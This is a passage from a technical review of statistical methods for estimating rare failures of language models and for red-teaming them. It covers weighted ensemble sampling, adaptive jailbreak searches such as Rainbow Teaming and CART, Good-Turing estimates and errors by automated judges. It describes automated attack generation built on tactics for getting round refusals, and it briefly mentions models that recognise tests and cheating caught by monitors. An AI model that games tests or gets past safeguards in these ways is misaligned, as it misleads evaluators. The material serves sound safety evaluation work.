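*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires no training. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who bounded the safety of whole conversations.) The method comes from physics, where researchers have used it since 1996 to simulate events such as proteins binding together. It changes only how many continuations each unfinished answer gets, not the model's token probabilities.

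The procedure for one prompt is:

1. Start N empty answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the target model extend every answer to the next checkpoint in the ordinary way.
3. Sort the unfinished answers into groups, using a guide that should separate promising ones from the rest.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the group's answers with replacement, in proportion to their weights, so that some answers get several copies and others disappear.
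5. Divide the group's total weight equally among its new members.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose there are eight unfinished answers, each with a weight of 1/8, and the guide scores seven of them low and one high. If each group gets four places, three low-scoring answers are dropped and the high-scoring answer becomes four copies. Each group's total weight is split evenly among its four places, so each remaining low-scoring answer has a weight of (7/8)/4 = 7/32 and each high-scoring copy has a weight of (1/8)/4 = 1/32. The weights still add up to 1.

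If the only failure comes from one of the four high-scoring copies, the estimate is 1/32, or about 3%. If it comes from one of the remaining low-scoring answers, the estimate is 7/32, or about 22%. The dropped low-scoring answers still count toward the estimate because their weight was added to the answers kept from the same group.

The averages therefore stay correct, but the precision may get better or worse. If the low-scoring answers never fail and the high-scoring one has a 50% chance of failing, reallocating the places cuts the variance from this stage to a quarter of what it was. If all eight answers have the same chance of failing, the guide is useless, and reallocating increases the variance by 56% because the weights are now uneven. For small failure rates, this reallocation helps only if the high-scoring answer is more than about seven times as likely to fail as each of the others.

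Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average with any guide and any grouping. But many answers within a run share the same beginning, so the whole run counts as one trial. The evaluator has to repeat the run to see how much the estimate varies.

### How much the weighted ensemble saved

In the first test, a small model continued a children's story, and a continuation counted as a failure if a classifier rated it highly toxic. For one story opening, direct sampling gave a failure rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues ran the weighted ensemble 40 times with each guide, using 14,336 samples per run. The gain is the number of direct samples needed for a given precision, divided by the number of weighted-ensemble samples. A gain below 1 means direct sampling needed fewer samples.

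| Guide | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs, per 100,000 | Final answers that were failures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity (layer 4), then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 76.7% | 2.16 |
| Internal activity (layer 3 and final layer), then toxicity score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 53.8% | 2.02 |
| Internal activity (layer 3), then toxicity score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 54.0% | 1.01 |
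| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| Random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.1% | 0.18 |

The best guides grouped answers by the model's internal activity early on and switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint. The score measures how toxic the text already is, which early in an answer is a poor predictor of how it will end. Using it from the start produced the highest share of failures, which is useful for collecting examples, but needed more than twice as many samples as direct sampling to estimate the failure rate with the same precision.

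Even the best guide left a lot of uncertainty, since the standard deviation between runs was larger than the estimate. The gain of about 2 is also much smaller than the 440-fold saving in the ideal splitting example, and it counts only samples, not the computation needed to score unfinished answers. The table also shows only selected guides, while an evaluator facing a new model would have to choose one without knowing which would work.

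The differences between the average estimates mean little because the reference rate is itself imprecise. It comes from about 13 failures in just over a million directly sampled answers, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. Four of the five averages fall inside that interval, and the fifth is just outside.

The same test included twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues. Liu and colleagues don't report gains for these methods, but the spread of the estimates implies gains of about 0.5 and 0.6. On this story, both methods would have been less precise than direct sampling with the same number of samples.

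The second test used harmful requests and larger models, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. The table shows results in three categories for Llama-3.1-8B, where the weighted ensemble used internal activity first and the harmfulness score later. The last column is the standard deviation expected from 1,024 direct samples, calculated from the reference rate.

| Category | Reference rate | Weighted ensemble estimate | Its standard deviation | Expected from direct sampling |
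|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52% | 0.50% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76% | 0.60% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07% | 0.16% |

The weighted ensemble came closer to the reference rates than the two rival methods. But direct sampling would have been about as precise for disinformation and probably more precise for hate and harassment. The weighted ensemble seems to have helped with illegal goods, the rarest category, though five runs are too few to measure the spread precisely. These failures are too common to show how the method would perform on a modern model that fails once in 100,000 answers.

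The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage if the definition of a failure changes later. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their samples. At the lowest threshold, direct sampling gave a rate of 28.9 in 100,000, and the three weighted-ensemble versions that used internal activity gave 28.5 to 29.5. The two rival methods gave about 11 and 12, because they had concentrated on text that met the original definition. An evaluator who expects to revise the judge's rule could therefore use the weighted ensemble to avoid rerunning the whole test.

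The best guides need access to the model's internal activity. Without it, an evaluator can use the judge's score throughout, but that guide did worse than direct sampling on the story. Liu and colleagues suggest using a separate embedding model to group unfinished answers and leave testing this to future work.

### Treating each turn as a checkpoint

Liu and colleagues tested splitting only on single answers to a fixed prompt. It could also work on conversations, with a checkpoint after each turn. A five-turn conversation would have four points at which to reallocate effort, and an evaluator could add more within each answer.

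This would require several things:

- **Copying a conversation.** The evaluator must be able to resume from the same point several times with fresh randomness. For a plain chat, resending the transcript is usually enough. An agent that edits files or uses websites would need a snapshot of its whole environment.
- **Keeping the original scheme.** After a split, every copy must choose its next prompt by the same rule as before. A walk that responds to refusals already works this way. Wang and colleagues' graph paths fix all the prompts in advance, so copies would share their remaining prompts and would differ only in the model's answers.
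- **A guide.** After each turn, the evaluator could group conversations by the judge's score so far, by whether the model refused, or by how close the last prompt was to the harmful request.
- **A rule for early failures.** If one harmful answer makes the whole conversation a failure, the evaluator can record its weight and stop it there.
- **A rule for dead ends.** If the scheme covers only full-length walks, the evaluator should divide the weight of the failures by the total weight of the completed walks. For this to work, a conversation that fails early must still continue far enough to show whether its walk would have been completed.

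The hardest part is finding a guide that detects every route to failure. Suppose a model fails in 2 of every 100,000 conversations. Half of these failures build up gradually, and the guide detects them early. The other half come suddenly, after conversations that look harmless. In a run of 1,000 conversations, 500 might go to the harmless-looking group, each with a weight of about 1/500.

The chance that at least one of those 500 fails is only 0.5%, so almost every run would miss the sudden failures and give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate. Importance sampling similarly misses failures that the altered model seldom writes. Getting similar estimates from several runs wouldn't show that the guide had found every kind of failure.

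None of the papers described here splits conversations at their turns. Eshra and colleagues test single prompts, and Xun and colleagues only note that their problem extends to a simulated user's prompts together with the target's replies. Salmani and Lewis's experiment is the closest, but it followed every branch of short conversations and didn't reallocate effort between them. An evaluator who tries splitting should first choose a failure common enough to measure directly, then check whether repeated runs give the same rate as direct measurement, with less spread.

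## Searching for many different failures and what each one costs

Most of the methods so far estimate how often a model fails. A developer who wants to repair the model also needs to know how many different ways it fails, because fixing one fault may leave the others untouched. An evaluator can look for more faults by letting each result guide the next attempt, but this makes progress and cost harder to measure.

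### Four meanings of coverage

Red teams often report their coverage, but the word can refer to four different quantities:

- the share of probability tested, or how much of what users send resembles something the evaluator has tried
- the share of categories on some list that have had at least one test
- the number of distinct failures found, after merging repeats of the same fault
- the estimated chance that the next trial will show a new kind of failure

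Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tests in each of 12 risk categories and records 300 failures, all of them examples of the same two faults. The campaign has tested every category, and because no fault appeared exactly once, the standard estimate of the chance of finding a new kind of failure (explained below) is zero. But the campaign has found only two distinct failures, and if the 12 categories make up 3% of user traffic, it has covered at most 3% of that traffic. Replaying 100,000 ordinary conversations would cover most of the traffic but might not include a single request about nerve agents.

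The number of distinct failures depends on how finely they are divided, for example by attack, by query or by topic. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,552 successful attacks on Llama-3-70B from one of its searches. The attacks used 1,321 different harmful queries, which a clustering program sorted into 14 topics.

One test per category also gives little evidence about that category. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore sets a minimum number of tests for each situation a system may encounter, and measures the probability that a situation encountered in deployment has had fewer tests than that.

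### Searching in a loop

An adaptive search repeats four steps:

1. Choose what to try next, using the results so far.
2. Test it on the target model.
3. Judge whether the answer is a failure.
4. Update the record that guides the next choice.

The walk that reacts to refusals adapts within a conversation but starts each new one from scratch. An adaptive search uses the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones. It often uses a second language model, here called the search model, to write the attempts.

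The main difficulty is keeping the failures different. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) reports this problem in a setup where one model wrote test questions for another. Training the question writer with a reward for each offensive reply raised its success rate but made its questions more alike. Such a reward does little to encourage the search for a second weakness once the question writer has found one that works.

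Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with this by keeping an archive of prompts in a grid, with risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found for that combination. The search takes a prompt from the archive, has a language model rewrite it to suit another cell, and keeps the new version if it works better than the prompt already there. One very effective prompt therefore can't displace the prompts in other cells. But the grid ensures variety only along the two dimensions its designers chose. If two unrelated faults fall in the same cell, the archive keeps an example of only one.

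Zymet and colleagues instead train a small network to choose the query and tactic for each attack. They start from a public collection of about 50,000 harmful queries and 13,000 tactics for getting round refusals. In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations, and the network predicts how likely each one is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then draws a random score for each combination from its predicted range, picks the combination with the highest score, and has a search model write the attack. Because the scores are random, an uncertain combination sometimes beats one with a higher predicted chance of success.

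A single setting controls how wide the ranges are. With wide ranges the search explores, and with narrow ones it mostly returns to what has worked. Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials of each version against Llama-3-70B, and another 10,000 that combined queries and tactics at random:

| Search | Successful attacks | Distinct harmful queries among them | Successes per distinct query |
|---|---|---|---|
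| Random combination | 876 | 864 | 1.0 |
| Exploratory version | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1.2 |
| Aggressive version | 4,500 | 1,052 | 4.3 |

The aggressive version succeeded 5.1 times as often as random combination but used only 1.2 times as many distinct queries. The exploratory version had about a third as many successes as the aggressive one but covered more queries. The exploratory version is therefore the better choice for finding many different failures, even though its success rate is lower.

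### CART: following weaknesses as they appear

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop from Microsoft Research. It begins with a test in each of 12 risk categories, then tests more often in the categories that have produced failures. About every fourth round starts from an existing benchmark case. To discourage repetition, the loop gives the search model short descriptions of the 12 latest tests and the five with the highest risk scores, and requires it to vary things like the language, format or role.

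To choose a category, CART draws a random number for each one from a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate is given the results so far:

random number ~ Beta(failures + 1, passes + 1)

The category with the highest number gets the next test. Suppose one category has produced five failures in ten tests, and another has produced none in its only test. The second will get the higher number 27% of the time. If it still has no failures after ten tests in total, that falls to 0.6%. But ten tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, so this rule can nearly abandon a category in which the model fails quite often. In a 99-round demonstration, the first 12 tests found no failures, and 58 of the remaining 87 went to two categories.

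Zhang and colleagues compared CART with sending benchmark prompts unchanged. They used 1,000 rounds per run for ordinary models and 3,200 for agents that use tools. CART produced a higher failure rate on every target with a baseline, and the gap was largest for agents, where the unchanged prompts found almost no failures. Finding one weakness many times would raise these rates as much as finding many different ones. On agents, a single category, the registration of malicious tools, dominated both the tests and the failures.

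The rates also depend heavily on the search model. In a separate experiment with Kimi K2.6 as the target, seven models each served as search model and as judge. Failure rates across the 49 combinations ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, compared with 0% to 5.5% for unchanged prompts. The average was 57.8% with GPT-5.5 as the search model and 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues therefore state that their results describe what the test policies discover, not how often failures occur in deployment.

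They also argue that the failure rate stabilizes as a run gets longer. With GPT-5.5 as the search model, the average rate across seven judges was 57.73% after 225 tests and 57.83% after 285. But a cumulative rate flattens partly because each new batch is a smaller share of all the tests. By the end, a batch of 15 tests with a failure rate 30 percentage points above the average would raise the cumulative rate by only about 1.6 points. A steady rate also can't show whether the search is still finding new kinds of failure.

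### ProEval: borrowing results from other models

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that starts with results from other models. If earlier models tended to fail on the same questions, a new model that fails one of them is more likely to fail the others. The system uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to predict the result for every question from these patterns and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

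For estimation, ProEval picks the questions that would most reduce the uncertainty in its estimate of the average. For discovery, it picks questions that the target will probably get wrong but whose outcome is still uncertain. It can also give a search model likely failures as examples and have it generate harder questions of the same sort. Another version assigns a topic each time so that the new questions don't all resemble the examples.

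ProEval estimates scores well when suitable past results exist. On four benchmarks, it needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than other methods to come within one percentage point of Gemini 2.5 Flash's true score. On benchmarks with no past results, a version that relied on the similarity between questions did worse than random sampling on three out of nine. Using past results from models that behaved differently from the target could multiply the error by up to 100.

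For discovery, Huang and colleagues made 100 attempts per run against Gemini 2.5 Flash, on general reasoning questions (StrategyQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Five of the methods they compared were:

| Method | Reasoning: failure rate | Reasoning: diversity | Maths: failure rate | Maths: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions from the pool | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Questions ProEval picked from the pool | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
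| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| New questions based on likely failures | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
| The same, with assigned topics | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

On the reasoning questions, picking from the pool gave the highest failure rate but the lowest diversity, while assigning topics gave the highest diversity but fewer failures than any other method, including unguided writing. On mathematics, assigning topics gave both a high failure rate and high diversity. Huang and colleagues report two to five times as many failures as other generation methods. For this target, that is true of mathematics but not of the reasoning questions, where their best writing method produced only 1.3 times as many failures as unguided writing.

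The diversity score averages how evenly the questions are spread over topics and how much their texts differ, and its formula caps it at 0.75. Questions on different topics can expose the same flaw in the model, so a high score doesn't guarantee many distinct failures. The failures here were wrong answers, not harmful ones.

### Finding errors and estimating accuracy

The replication by Asgari and colleagues on models that classify computer code is useful here because every test case has a known correct label. They could therefore measure how many errors each strategy found and how far its accuracy estimate was from the truth. The table gives median results for 200 tests, in two of their three tasks, when the strategies were guided by the gap between the model's two most likely labels:

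| Strategy | Duplicate code: estimation error | Duplicate code: errors found | Security flaws: estimation error | Security flaws: errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2.5 points | 41 | 3.4 points | 77 |
| Diversity-aware sampling (KCenterHT) | 2.2 points | 42 | 3.2 points | 77 |
| Failure-seeking (DeepEST) | 4.9 points | 77 | 9.3 points | 95 |
| Failure-seeking (RHC-S) | 11.1 points | 92 | 13.9 points | 94 |

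Diversity-aware sampling is stratified sampling with groups that span the whole range of the guiding score. This strategy and a closely related one gave the most accurate estimates across tasks and test sizes, but the advantage was small. In the table, random sampling would need about 13% to 29% more tests to match the accuracy of diversity-aware sampling, which found hardly any more errors than random sampling.

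The failure-seeking strategies found up to 2.3 times as many errors as random sampling, but their estimates were roughly two to four times as far off, even after weighting to correct for biased selection. The classifiers made errors often enough for random sampling to find dozens. Harmful answers are usually much rarer, so a search has more room to improve on random sampling.

### The rising cost of each new kind

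Even without adaptation, each new kind of failure tends to cost more than the last. Suppose a model has ten kinds of failure, each of which appears in 1 of every 1,000 trials. At the start, any of the ten would be new, so a discovery has a probability of 10 in 1,000 and takes 100 trials on average. When only one kind is left, finding it takes another 1,000. In general, after k kinds:

average trials until the next new kind = 1,000 / (10 − k)

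Adding up all ten steps gives about 2,930 trials, of which the last kind takes more than a third.

A discovery curve plots the number of kinds of failure found against the number of trials. In this example, it reaches 6.3 kinds on average after 1,000 trials, 8.6 after 2,000 and 9.5 after 3,000. The flattening shows that evaluators have found nearly every kind common enough to appear at that scale, but rarer kinds may remain. If the model had ten more kinds, each appearing in 1 in 100,000 trials, the curve would look almost the same for the first 5,000 trials, because the first of these rarer kinds would take 10,000 trials on average to appear.

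### Estimating the chance of something new

The standard estimate comes from Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) traces its first publication to Good in 1953, and it is now called the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next trial shows a new kind = (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of trials)

If ten kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 2,000 trials, the estimated chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is 10/2,000, or 0.5%. That is about one new kind in the next 200 trials. The figure is rough, because a repeat of the campaign could easily have produced 7 or 13 such kinds instead of ten.

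The formula works because a kind with failure rate p has probability p × (1 − p)^(n−1) of first appearing on trial n, and n times that probability of appearing exactly once in n trials. Dividing the number of kinds seen once by n therefore gives, on average, the chance that trial n reveals a new kind, whatever the failure rates are and however many kinds exist.

Individual estimates can still be too low. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) recommend the formula as a cautious upper bound for software releases. It is cautious on average, but in their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it fell below the true value 47% of the time. With the ten more common and ten rarer kinds above, about 44% of 5,000-trial runs would have no kind that appears exactly once. The estimate would then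 be zero, while the true chance of a new kind would be about 1 in 6,000.

Evaluators can look further ahead by also counting the kinds seen twice, three times and so on. The number of new kinds they should expect from doubling the trials is:

(seen once) − (seen twice) + (seen three times) − …

If ten kinds of failure have appeared once, four twice and one three times, another 2,000 trials should reveal about seven new kinds (10 − 4 + 1). This sum becomes unstable when the forecast extends beyond double the original number of trials. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how much knowledge a language model has but has not yet expressed.

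An evaluator who recalculates the estimate after every trial and stops when it first looks low will tend to stop after a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with an upper limit that remains valid however often the evaluator checks it. The method is like a series of bets that the chance of finding a new kind of failure is below a threshold such as 1%. In its simplest form, a gambler's money grows by 1% after each trial with nothing new and falls by 99% after each new kind. If the chance of a new kind is still 1% or more, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the money by 20, so doing so is good evidence that the chance is lower. This takes 302 trials in a row without a new kind, close to the 299 that the usual formula requires for a limit of 1%.

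A gambler who started betting on the first trial would lose nearly everything to the early discoveries, so the full method averages over many starting times and bet sizes. Li and colleagues tested it on records of programmers working with coding agents, sorting the agents' failures into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the limit on the chance of meeting a new kind of failure below 10%, which is still high. Broader categories would have lowered that chance, and testing could have ended sooner without the agents being any safer.

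### Why adaptive search distorts the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes independent draws from one fixed source. Whole conversations drawn by a fixed rule satisfy this, but adaptive searches don't.

Software fuzzing helps explain the problem. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a program to make it fail. Böhme treated the discovery of bugs like the discovery of species and used the Good-Turing estimate to decide when a fuzzer could stop. But as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out, a bug's frequency in fuzzing is the probability that the fuzzer's input generator triggers it. Users may encounter a bug every day even if the generator rarely triggers it.

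In an adaptive search, that probability also changes during the campaign. Suppose each of ten kinds of failure appears in 1 of every 5,000 uniform prompts. The search soon learns to produce four of them in 1 of every 50 attempts each, but as a result it produces each of the other six in only 1 of every 50,000. After 10,000 attempts, it has produced each of the four about 200 times, but probably only about one failure from the other six combined.

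The Good-Turing estimate is then 1 in 10,000, which is about right for the search's own next attempt. But the five kinds still unseen together appear in 1 of every 1,000 uniform prompts, so the estimate is ten times too low for uniform prompts. It can also be too high, because a search that keeps moving to new subjects may collect single sightings faster than uniform draws would.

Li and colleagues correct for this by giving each new kind an importance-sampling weight, which is the input's probability in deployment divided by its probability under the search. To limit the weights, the evaluator can draw a fixed share of the inputs from the deployment distribution. If that share is one in five, no weight can exceed five. The correction works when the search chooses from a list of prompts with known probabilities, but not when a search model writes new prompts whose probabilities are unknown.

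An evaluator in that position can stop the search, freeze the list of known kinds of failure and draw a fresh uniform sample. If 1,000 draws contain no unlisted kind, the chance that another draw from that pool will contain one is below about 0.3%.

### Cost per distinct failure

The cost of a campaign includes every model it uses, so a fair comparison divides all of it by the number of distinct failures:

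cost per distinct failure = (target calls × price + judge calls × price + search-model calls × price) / (distinct failures found)

A uniform trial with a single prompt takes two calls, one to the target and one to the judge. A CART round takes about three, because the search model also writes the prompt.

Zymet and colleagues measured computing time. A campaign against Llama-3-70B took 100 to 120 GPU-hours. Assuming 110 hours for each campaign, a successful attack took 7.5 GPU-minutes with random combination and 1.5 with the aggressive version. The gap was much smaller per distinct query, at 7.6 minutes for random combination and 6.3 for the aggressive version. The exploratory version took the least time per distinct query, at 5.0 minutes. Random combination doesn't need the GPU that trains the network, and excluding that GPU would lower its time per distinct query to about 6.9 minutes, further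 reducing the aggressive version's small advantage.

Li and colleagues also tried a cheap automated judge, with people checking a sample of its labels. This cut the number of human labels from 3,045 to 896 but increased the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. If we ignore the cost of the automated judge, this method saves money when a human label costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a session.

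No experiment compares uniform sampling, walks and adaptive search on cost per distinct failure at the same budget, so the following comparison uses invented rates. It assumes that:

- every call costs the same, the judge checks every answer, and the evaluator finishes every conversation
- the model has 15 kinds of failure, of which ten can follow a single prompt and five appear only after related turns
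- uniform sampling sends single prompts and finds each of the first ten kinds in 1 of every 5,000
- walks have five prompts, and each conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing each of the five conversational kinds and six of the other ten, but the graph excludes the remaining four
- adaptive search sends single prompts and behaves as in the previous example, with no time lost to learning

The middle columns are for a budget of 30,000 calls. Under uniform sampling, this yields 15,000 answers from the target, compared with the 68,000 per model in Wang and colleagues' main tests.

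| Scheme | Trials | Failures | Distinct kinds | Calls per failure | Calls per distinct kind | Calls per distinct kind with a budget of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 15,000 | 30 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 3,160 | 1,160 |
| Walks | 3,000 | 33 | 10.5 | 910 | 2,870 | 1,050 |
| Adaptive | 10,000 | 801 | 5.1 | 37 | 5,900 | 730 |

With the smaller budget, adaptive search needs the fewest calls per distinct kind of failure, because it finds its four easy kinds almost at once. With the larger budget it needs the most, because nearly all the extra calls find the same four again. It still needs by far the fewest calls per failure, counting repeats, so an evaluator who tracked only that figure would have no reason to stop or change method. Forcing the search to spread its attempts, as Rainbow Teaming's archive does, could improve its result.

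Combining schemes also helps, because each one misses kinds of failure that another can find. Splitting the 30,000 calls equally between uniform sampling and walks would find 12.7 kinds on average. That is about 2,360 calls per kind, fewer than any of the three schemes needs alone.

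## Checking a result before relying on it

The cost comparison above counted every flagged answer as a real failure. But judges make mistakes, and when failures are rare, wrongly flagged answers can easily outnumber them. Under any scheme, an evaluator can also miscount trials, stop when the results suit them, or test a model that recognises the test.

### Mistakes by the judge

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 answers, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 0.5% of safe answers. A million answers would contain 100 failures and produce about 5,000 false flags, so about 98% of the flags would be false. The measured failure rate would be 0.51%, 51 times the true rate. A model 100 times safer would have a measured rate of 0.50%, so the two models would look nearly the same.

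Importance sampling doesn't solve this, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the target model's answers, rightly or wrongly. In the earlier example, an altered model produced 100 failures in 1,000 answers, with an average weight of 0.001. If the judge also flagged 0.5% of the other 900 answers, there would be four or five false flags. Safe answers have weights of about 1, since both models write them about equally often, so these flags would raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. A person could read all of the roughly 105 flagged answers and remove the false flags.

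There is also a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways in which a judge comes to flag an answer:

share flagged = detection rate × failure rate + false-flag rate × (1 − failure rate)

The detection rate is the share of failures that the judge flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of safe answers that it flags. Rearranging gives:

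failure rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, this is (0.50995% − 0.5%) / (100% − 0.5%), or 0.01%, which is correct. But an evaluator would have to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled answers. If they estimated the false-flag rate at 0.4%, the corrected failure rate would be about 1 in 900. If they estimated it at 0.6%, the result would be negative. They would need about 500,000 labelled safe answers just to reduce the standard error of the false-flag rate to 0.01 percentage points, which is as large as the failure rate itself. Reading the 5,100 flagged answers instead would take about a hundredth of the work.

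Reading the flagged answers doesn't reveal the failures the judge missed. An evaluator can estimate how many there are by running the judge on known failures. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI presents its counts as lower bounds.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the judge misses failures. If a judge flags none of 520 answers, the 95% upper limit on the rate of flagged failures is 0.57%. If the judge detects only 56% of failures, the limit on the rate of all failures is 0.57% divided by 0.56, or about 1.0%.

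### Measured error rates

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges on the same answers from two Llama models. For one method of attack, a member of the team labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found 48 failures. They report the mistakes of four judges:

| Judge | Failures missed (of 48) | Safe answers flagged (of 992) | Measured failure rate |
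|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

The false-flag rates run from 0.6% to 4.5%, so the 0.5% in the example above was optimistic. OpenAI Moderation missed 35 of the 48 failures, but it still came closest of the four to the human figure of 4.6% because its false flags happened to offset most of the misses.

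The choice of judge also changed which model looked safer. The human labels gave failure rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, too close to tell which was safer. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, partly because it missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. It wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers, and nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about weapons.

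The standard correction would make OpenAI Moderation's comparison worse. Applying its combined error rates for the two models gives corrected failure rates of about −5% for Llama 2 and 14% for Llama 3. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the two weaknesses responsible. First, using one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them, but OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged three times as many of Llama 3's answers as of Llama 2's. Second, the correction is unstable when the detection rate and the false-flag rate are close together. Here they are 27% and 4.5%, so the formula multiplies any error in the share flagged by more than four. An evaluator who uses the correction should label answers from each model under test.

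These figures come from two old models and one person's labels, and some of the disagreements are about what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues' annotator counted fake news only if it could plausibly mislead someone, while some judges flagged obvious parodies. The failure rate also depends on the scoring threshold. For one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% with a threshold of 3, but 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

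Other checks give very different error rates. In *SARSteer* (2025), which tests models that accept audio, people checked 500 of the judge's labels. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe answers and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. Overall agreement was 90.8%, but with that false-flag rate, a model that never failed would have a measured failure rate of about 14%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,442 human-verified labels covering several attacks and target models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, and they greatly overstated how often attacks succeeded. One explanation it gives is that an attack can appear to improve just by producing more responses that the judge wrongly flags as harmful.

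Adaptive search is especially vulnerable to judge errors because it learns from the judge's verdicts. If the judge always flags a certain kind of harmless answer, the search will learn to elicit more answers of that kind. Evaluators should therefore measure the judge's errors on answers collected with the scheme they are using, since a judge that does well on a general test set may do much worse on the answers a search finds. Anthropic also advises evaluators to consider using a judge model different from the models under test, and to read a sample of transcripts themselves.

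### A hundred linked probes are one trial

Suppose an expert sends a model 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the earlier replies, and finds no failure. Because the prompts are not independent, the whole campaign counts as one trial, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 95%. Counting the prompts as 100 independent trials would wrongly lower that limit to about 3%. Kaur calls this kind of miscounting the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the statistics in their own favour. A second trial would need a different expert or random seed.

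One campaign can still be strong evidence if it is good at telling unsafe models from safe ones. Kaur measures this with the probability that the campaign finds a failure in an unsafe model (q₁) and the probability that it finds one in an acceptably safe model (q₀). After n campaigns without a failure:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

This is the formula for clean benchmark results with campaigns in place of prompts. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, the ratio for one clean campaign is 0.1/0.9, which divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if the unsafe model failed on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the safe one on 1 in 2,000.

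If q₁ is still 90% but q₀ is 85%, a clean campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. Five in a row divide them by 7.6, which is less than a single clean campaign achieves in the first case. Finding a failure is even less informative, since it multiplies the odds by just 1.06, compared with nine in the first case. Both procedures have the same 90% success rate against unsafe models, so that figure alone can't show which one is worth running. (Kaur reports the results in bits, where one bit halves the odds. A clean campaign is worth 3.17 bits in the first case and 0.58 in the second.)

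An evaluator can't measure q₁ on the target model, because nobody yet knows whether the target has the fault. They need a reference model known to have it. Without one, a campaign that finds nothing could mean either that the target doesn't have the fault or that the campaign missed it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

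The evaluator also has to run enough campaigns against the reference model. Nine successes in ten campaigns give a 95% interval for q₁ from 56% to nearly 100%. At the lower end, with q₀ at 10%, a clean campaign would only halve the odds. A reference model that gives harmful answers freely would make the campaign look better than it is, because such a model is much easier to catch than one that fails only in unusual conversations. Measuring q₀ is harder, because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe enough. If evaluators can only put an upper limit on q₀, they can use it to estimate cautiously how much a clean campaign lowers the odds.

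### Stopping early and choosing afterwards

The standard intervals require a fixed number of trials, so they don't apply if an evaluator stops as soon as a failure appears. If the true failure rate is 1% and evaluators always stop at the first failure and report one divided by the number of trials, their reports will average 4.7%. Early failures cause most of the error. One evaluator in 100 sees a failure on the first trial and reports a rate of 100%, which alone adds a percentage point to the average. An evaluator who wants to stop after a set number of failures can continue until the tenth failure, then divide nine by one less than the number of trials, which gives the right rate on average.

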